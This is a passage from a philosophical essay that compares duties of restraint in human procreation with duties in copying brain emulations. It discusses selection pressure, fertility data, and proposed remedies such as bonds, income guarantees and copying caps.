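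Replication futility is much harder to believe about suffering. It would imply that a firm that runs the same hour of torture a thousand times does no more harm than one that runs it once. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if one being splits into five and one of them dies ten minutes later, the death is less tragic than that of someone unique. That is plausible, because the other four still remember and care about almost everything the dead one did. But if one of the five were in pain, the existence of the other four would do nothing to relieve it. Someone could hold that repeated happiness adds little while repeated misery adds up in full, but they would have to explain the difference, as defenders of the procreation asymmetry must. Makers who don't know how to count copies have good reason to count each one that might suffer, because mistaking a thousand victims for one would be far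 worse than the reverse mistake.

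## Whether voluntary restraint can survive competition

A couple can use contraception and a maker can leave a scan in storage, but neither can force anyone else to do the same. If people who accept the duty have fewer children than people who ignore it, and children take after their parents, the share of people who accept it will shrink with each generation.

### Galton Darwin and Hardin

Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, made this argument seven years before the United States approved the pill. In *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (1953), he imagined a cheap contraceptive "pill" that anybody could use. People who took it would tend to have smaller families, so biology would put "a strong premium in favour of refusal". He expected the most conspicuous result to be the growth of any religion that forbade the pill, because most children adopt their parents'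 creed.

Galton Darwin also predicted a slower change in instinct. Sexual desire had always been enough to produce the next generation, but contraception let people satisfy it without having children. People who directly wanted children would then have the most descendants, and over thousands of years that wish would spread and strengthen. He admitted that his argument would fail if contraception did not make families smaller.

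The ecologist Garrett Hardin used the argument against moral appeals in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He compared parents to herdsmen on a shared pasture, who each keep all the profit from an extra animal but bear only a fraction of the damage. He argued that asking people to hold back for the common good "works toward the elimination of conscience from the race". The argument does not require conscience to be genetic, only that children learn it at home if it is not. He also thought such appeals implicitly insulted people by suggesting that anyone who complied was a simpleton making room for everybody else.

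Hardin, like Malthus, was worried about overpopulation, and his argument is weaker against a duty owed on account of the child. He wrote that if the children of improvident parents simply starved, there would be no public interest in controlling births. For someone concerned with the child's own life, the duty is strongest when the child would starve. Selection also acts less strongly against people who follow this duty. A couple who wait two years and then have as many children as they would have had anyway leave about as many descendants as a couple who don't wait, and they aren't simpletons, because they get a better-off child. People who ignore the duty gain no descendants from children who die young. Selection works against the duty mainly when following it means having fewer children and those who ignore it have children who are poor but live to become parents.

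### How fast the unrestrained would spread

Suppose 1 per cent of couples have three children and the rest have two, people marry within their own group, and everyone has as many children as their parents did. The minority grows by half in each generation while the majority stays the same size. For every 99 people in the majority, the minority grows from 1 to about 86 after 11 generations and about 130 after 12. At 30 years to a generation, the group with larger families outnumbers the other after 360 years.

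That result depends heavily on everyone having as many children as their parents did. The table shows what happens if some of the minority's children have two children instead of three, and none of the majority's children have three instead of two.

| Children who keep to large families | Minority's growth per generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | Majority after 12 generations |
| 90% | 35% | Majority after 18 generations |
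| 80% | 20% | Share levels off at 40% |
| 60% | −10% | Dies out |

If the minority keeps 80 per cent of its children, it goes on growing but loses so many to the majority that it never catches up. To overtake the majority, it has to keep more than five-sixths of them. Hardin remarked that anyone who denied that attitudes pass to children would have to explain the point of education. But teachers, doctors and friends educate other people's children too, so restraint can also spread by persuasion.

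### Evidence from falling birth rates

The prediction requires that differences in family size persist, that children inherit them, and that no general fall in births outweighs them.

The differences are large. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?* gives 2025 figures of 0.8 births per woman in South Korea and 5.9 in Somalia and Chad. In the Extropy essay, Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, a North American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. But Hutterite families have become much smaller since the middle of the twentieth century, so even a strict creed may not keep families large. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) studied 236 countries since 1950 and found that in 219 of them fertility was trending downwards for country-specific reasons, with no sign of levelling off.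 They guess that very religious societies will sustain about 1.8 births per woman, still below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population.

The tendency to have large families is inherited, but only weakly. In developed countries, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, each additional sibling goes with about 4 per cent more children. If people with one sibling have two children on average, people with five siblings would have about 2.3, far fewer than the six their parents had. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s, though most earlier studies of rich countries had found it stable or growing.

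Even if family size is only weakly inherited, inheritance could eventually raise fertility. Collins and Page (2018) argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that forecasters go wrong by ignoring it. Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?* reports their figures. If heritability is 0.3, meaning that about 30 per cent of the variation in family size passes from parents to children, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman in 2100, instead of 1.82. But Collins and Page assume that average fertility will soon stop falling for other reasons.

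Voluntary restraint has not stopped yet. In 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 per cent of the world's people, had fewer than 2.1 births per woman, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where lifetime births per woman had fallen low, they had not recovered. Galiani and Sosa's *Composition Beats Collapse* reaches the opposite forecast from a model of how parents pass on their culture. In the model, groups that have many children and retain them as members become a larger share of the population, until the whole population grows. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick concede that a shift of this kind could make their own forecast wrong.

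The two sides could both be partly right, because the makeup of a population can change while it shrinks. If a minority of 1 per cent has 1.8 children per couple and everyone else has 1.2, a ratio of three to two, the minority still becomes the majority after 12 generations, assuming perfect inheritance. By then the total population has fallen to half of one per cent of its original size.

None of these studies measured conscience. Most people with small families wanted small families, and a couple with five children may be rich and devoted to them. So if selection is at work, it probably favours wanting children, and there is no evidence that it favours indifference to how the children live. A stronger wish for children would still make people less inclined to refrain from having them. It would also weaken the duty to refrain, because going without children would be a heavier burden.

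### Why emulations are different

Suppose that 1 emulation in 100 doubles its numbers every month and the others never copy themselves. For every 99 that refrain, there are 64 copiers after six months, 128 after seven, and 4,096 after a year. The assumption of perfect inheritance is doubtful for human families but nearly true here, because a copy starts with all of its original's values, including its willingness to be copied.

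In the Extropy essay, Hanson argued that technology and the economy change too fast for natural selection to catch up among humans, but that emulations could reproduce as fast as their world changed. Copying would also transmit values so reliably that new ideas would have less chance to interfere. Lenders would speed up selection by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan.

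He expected selection to favour emulations that copied themselves whenever it brought the best long-term financial return. Emulations that copied themselves just because they liked having copies would become numerous for a while, then lose out because too many of the copies could not earn enough to support themselves. Those too reluctant to copy themselves would also lose out. Prudent restraint would therefore survive, but restraint for the copy's sake would survive only where it was profitable. A maker who gave every copy a free afternoon would lose ground to one who did not, unless rested copies did enough extra work to cover the cost.

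The same pressure applies to ending lives. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of part of chapter 11 of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his view that copying an emulation for a task and then turning the copy off would often be convenient. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that owners could delete an outdated mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. A firm that refused would pay to run workers slower than its rivals'.

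### Four possible remedies

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules like taxes and parking fines that most of the people affected accept. Coercion has a terrible record when applied to human births, including forced sterilisations in the United States. Rules about emulations could be enforced through computers and bank accounts instead of anyone's body. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept a rule for human beings who had the same abilities. They think that if people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would soon restrict how many babies anyone could make.

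**Makers support their copies.** One restriction they mention is a bond, large enough to meet a child's needs, that prospective parents would have to post before creating it. A bond makes whoever decides to create a mind bear the cost, and it still protects the mind if its maker goes bankrupt. Paying $10 a day indefinitely would take a bond of $73,000 at 5 per cent annual interest, but only about $300 if investments double every month, as they might in Hanson's scenario. Officials might set the bond during the boom and find it far too small when growth slows. Courts could enforce the rule if companies that rent out hardware had to check for a bond before starting a new mind.

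Some commenters on *Superintelligence 18* proposed making a lineage of copies responsible for itself, with one vote and one basic income shared by its members. That removes the incentive to make copies for their votes or benefits. But another commenter asked how anyone could protect members from abuse if the lineage was free to delete them. If members may leave and claim full rights of their own, a lineage can again create as many claimants as it likes. The proposal's defender suggested a yearly quota on departures, which turns the proposal into a kind of cap.

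Guaranteeing every new mind a minimum income protects a copy even when its maker is poor, dishonest or impossible to find, and it lets the copy refuse a bad job. But it also gives people a financial reason to make more copies. Suppose a fund can spend $1 million a day and the minimum is $50 a day, so it can support 20,000 emulations. If 1,000 emulations double their numbers every month, they exhaust the fund in the fifth month. After seven months there are 128,000, and the fund can pay each less than $8 a day, which does not cover running costs of $10. Taxing the emulations would not help much if they earn subsistence wages. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans would suffer first, because an equal payment would fall below what a human needs long before it fell below what a digital mind needs. A state could enforce the taxes, but the guarantee would not last without a bond or a cap as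 well.

**Copying is capped.** A quota would directly limit growth in numbers and could keep wages well above subsistence, but it would be hard to enforce. Hanson warned that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow the copying that others forbade, and that even a world government might miss secret copying. He preferred a tax on copies, with the proceeds going to people who lost out, though he noted that this would take money from poor copies to pay relatively rich humans. In a 1969 reply to Hardin, the political scientist Beryl Crowe argued that no state can keep coercing its people when about a tenth of them actively resist, short of genocide, and that regulated industries tend to capture their regulators. Resistance by emulations would be even harder to contain. If a tenth of them evaded a cap and doubled every month, they would outnumber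 the law-abiding after four months and could vote to abolish the cap, unless each original had to share its vote with its copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

Reliable inheritance could also favour restraint. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to keep the rules, including when they design their successors. One worry is that this manipulates the minds. Part of Shulman and Bostrom's reply, according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, is that nobody could make a digital mind without shaping what it wants. An emulation, however, starts with the wishes of the person it copies unless somebody edits them. Scanning volunteers who already support a cap would be better, but this works only if opponents cannot start copies of their own.

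One response to competition is to accept its outcome. Hanson argues that an emulation that chooses to copy itself shows that it prefers many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he urges people to study the lives of such descendants from the descendants' own point of view before rejecting them. This response requires no enforced limit on numbers, although someone would still have to prevent theft and torture. But competition rewards productive minds whether or not they are happy. Bostrom warns that the most productive minds may eventually not be conscious, which would leave an advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. So even people who like the early results of competition have reason to want some power to stop it later.

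### "Someone else will do it"

A maker who sees no prospect of enforcement may conclude that refusing is pointless. Hanson came close to this view in the Extropy essay when he discussed using drugs or torture to change emulations' values. He did not advocate such experiments, but he predicted that if they worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them". That prediction alone does not excuse a maker who uses such methods.

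Parents can hardly excuse themselves by saying that others would do the same anyway, because nobody else can have their child. If a couple's child would probably suffer, the couple can prevent that suffering by not conceiving, however many children their neighbours have. This remains true even if Galton Darwin was right that the careless will one day outnumber everyone else. Mill's other ground for restraint, the harm to workers' wages, is more vulnerable to this excuse, since one couple's restraint has no noticeable effect on wages if others have more children.

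A rival who holds the same emulation file can start the same person. Suppose the emulation's life would be worth minus 20, running it would earn a firm 15, and there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will run it if the firm refuses. Refusing then prevents only 2 units of expected harm, so on a simple weighing of that harm against the 15 forgone, the firm has no duty to refuse. If the life would be worth minus 500, refusing prevents 50 units, and the firm has a duty to refuse unless the chance that a rival will run it exceeds 97 per cent.

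These calculations apply only if the firm's refusal would cause the rival to start the emulation. Two firms can run the same file at once, so if the rival will run it anyway, a firm that also runs it creates a second victim. But in a market with room for only so many workers, one copy may displace another. A firm has a good defence if running an emulation and treating it decently keeps a cruel rival out of business, but not if it would treat the emulation just as badly.

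Many people will also reject the weighing itself. A burglar is still guilty even if a second burglar was waiting, and a miserable emulation can blame the firm that started it even if another firm would have done the same. By Scanlon's test, the emulation could reasonably reject a principle that excused each maker because others would have done the same, since it would excuse all of them for creating a life that each should have refused to create. The firm that first releases a scan has the weakest excuse, because nobody else could have run it before then.
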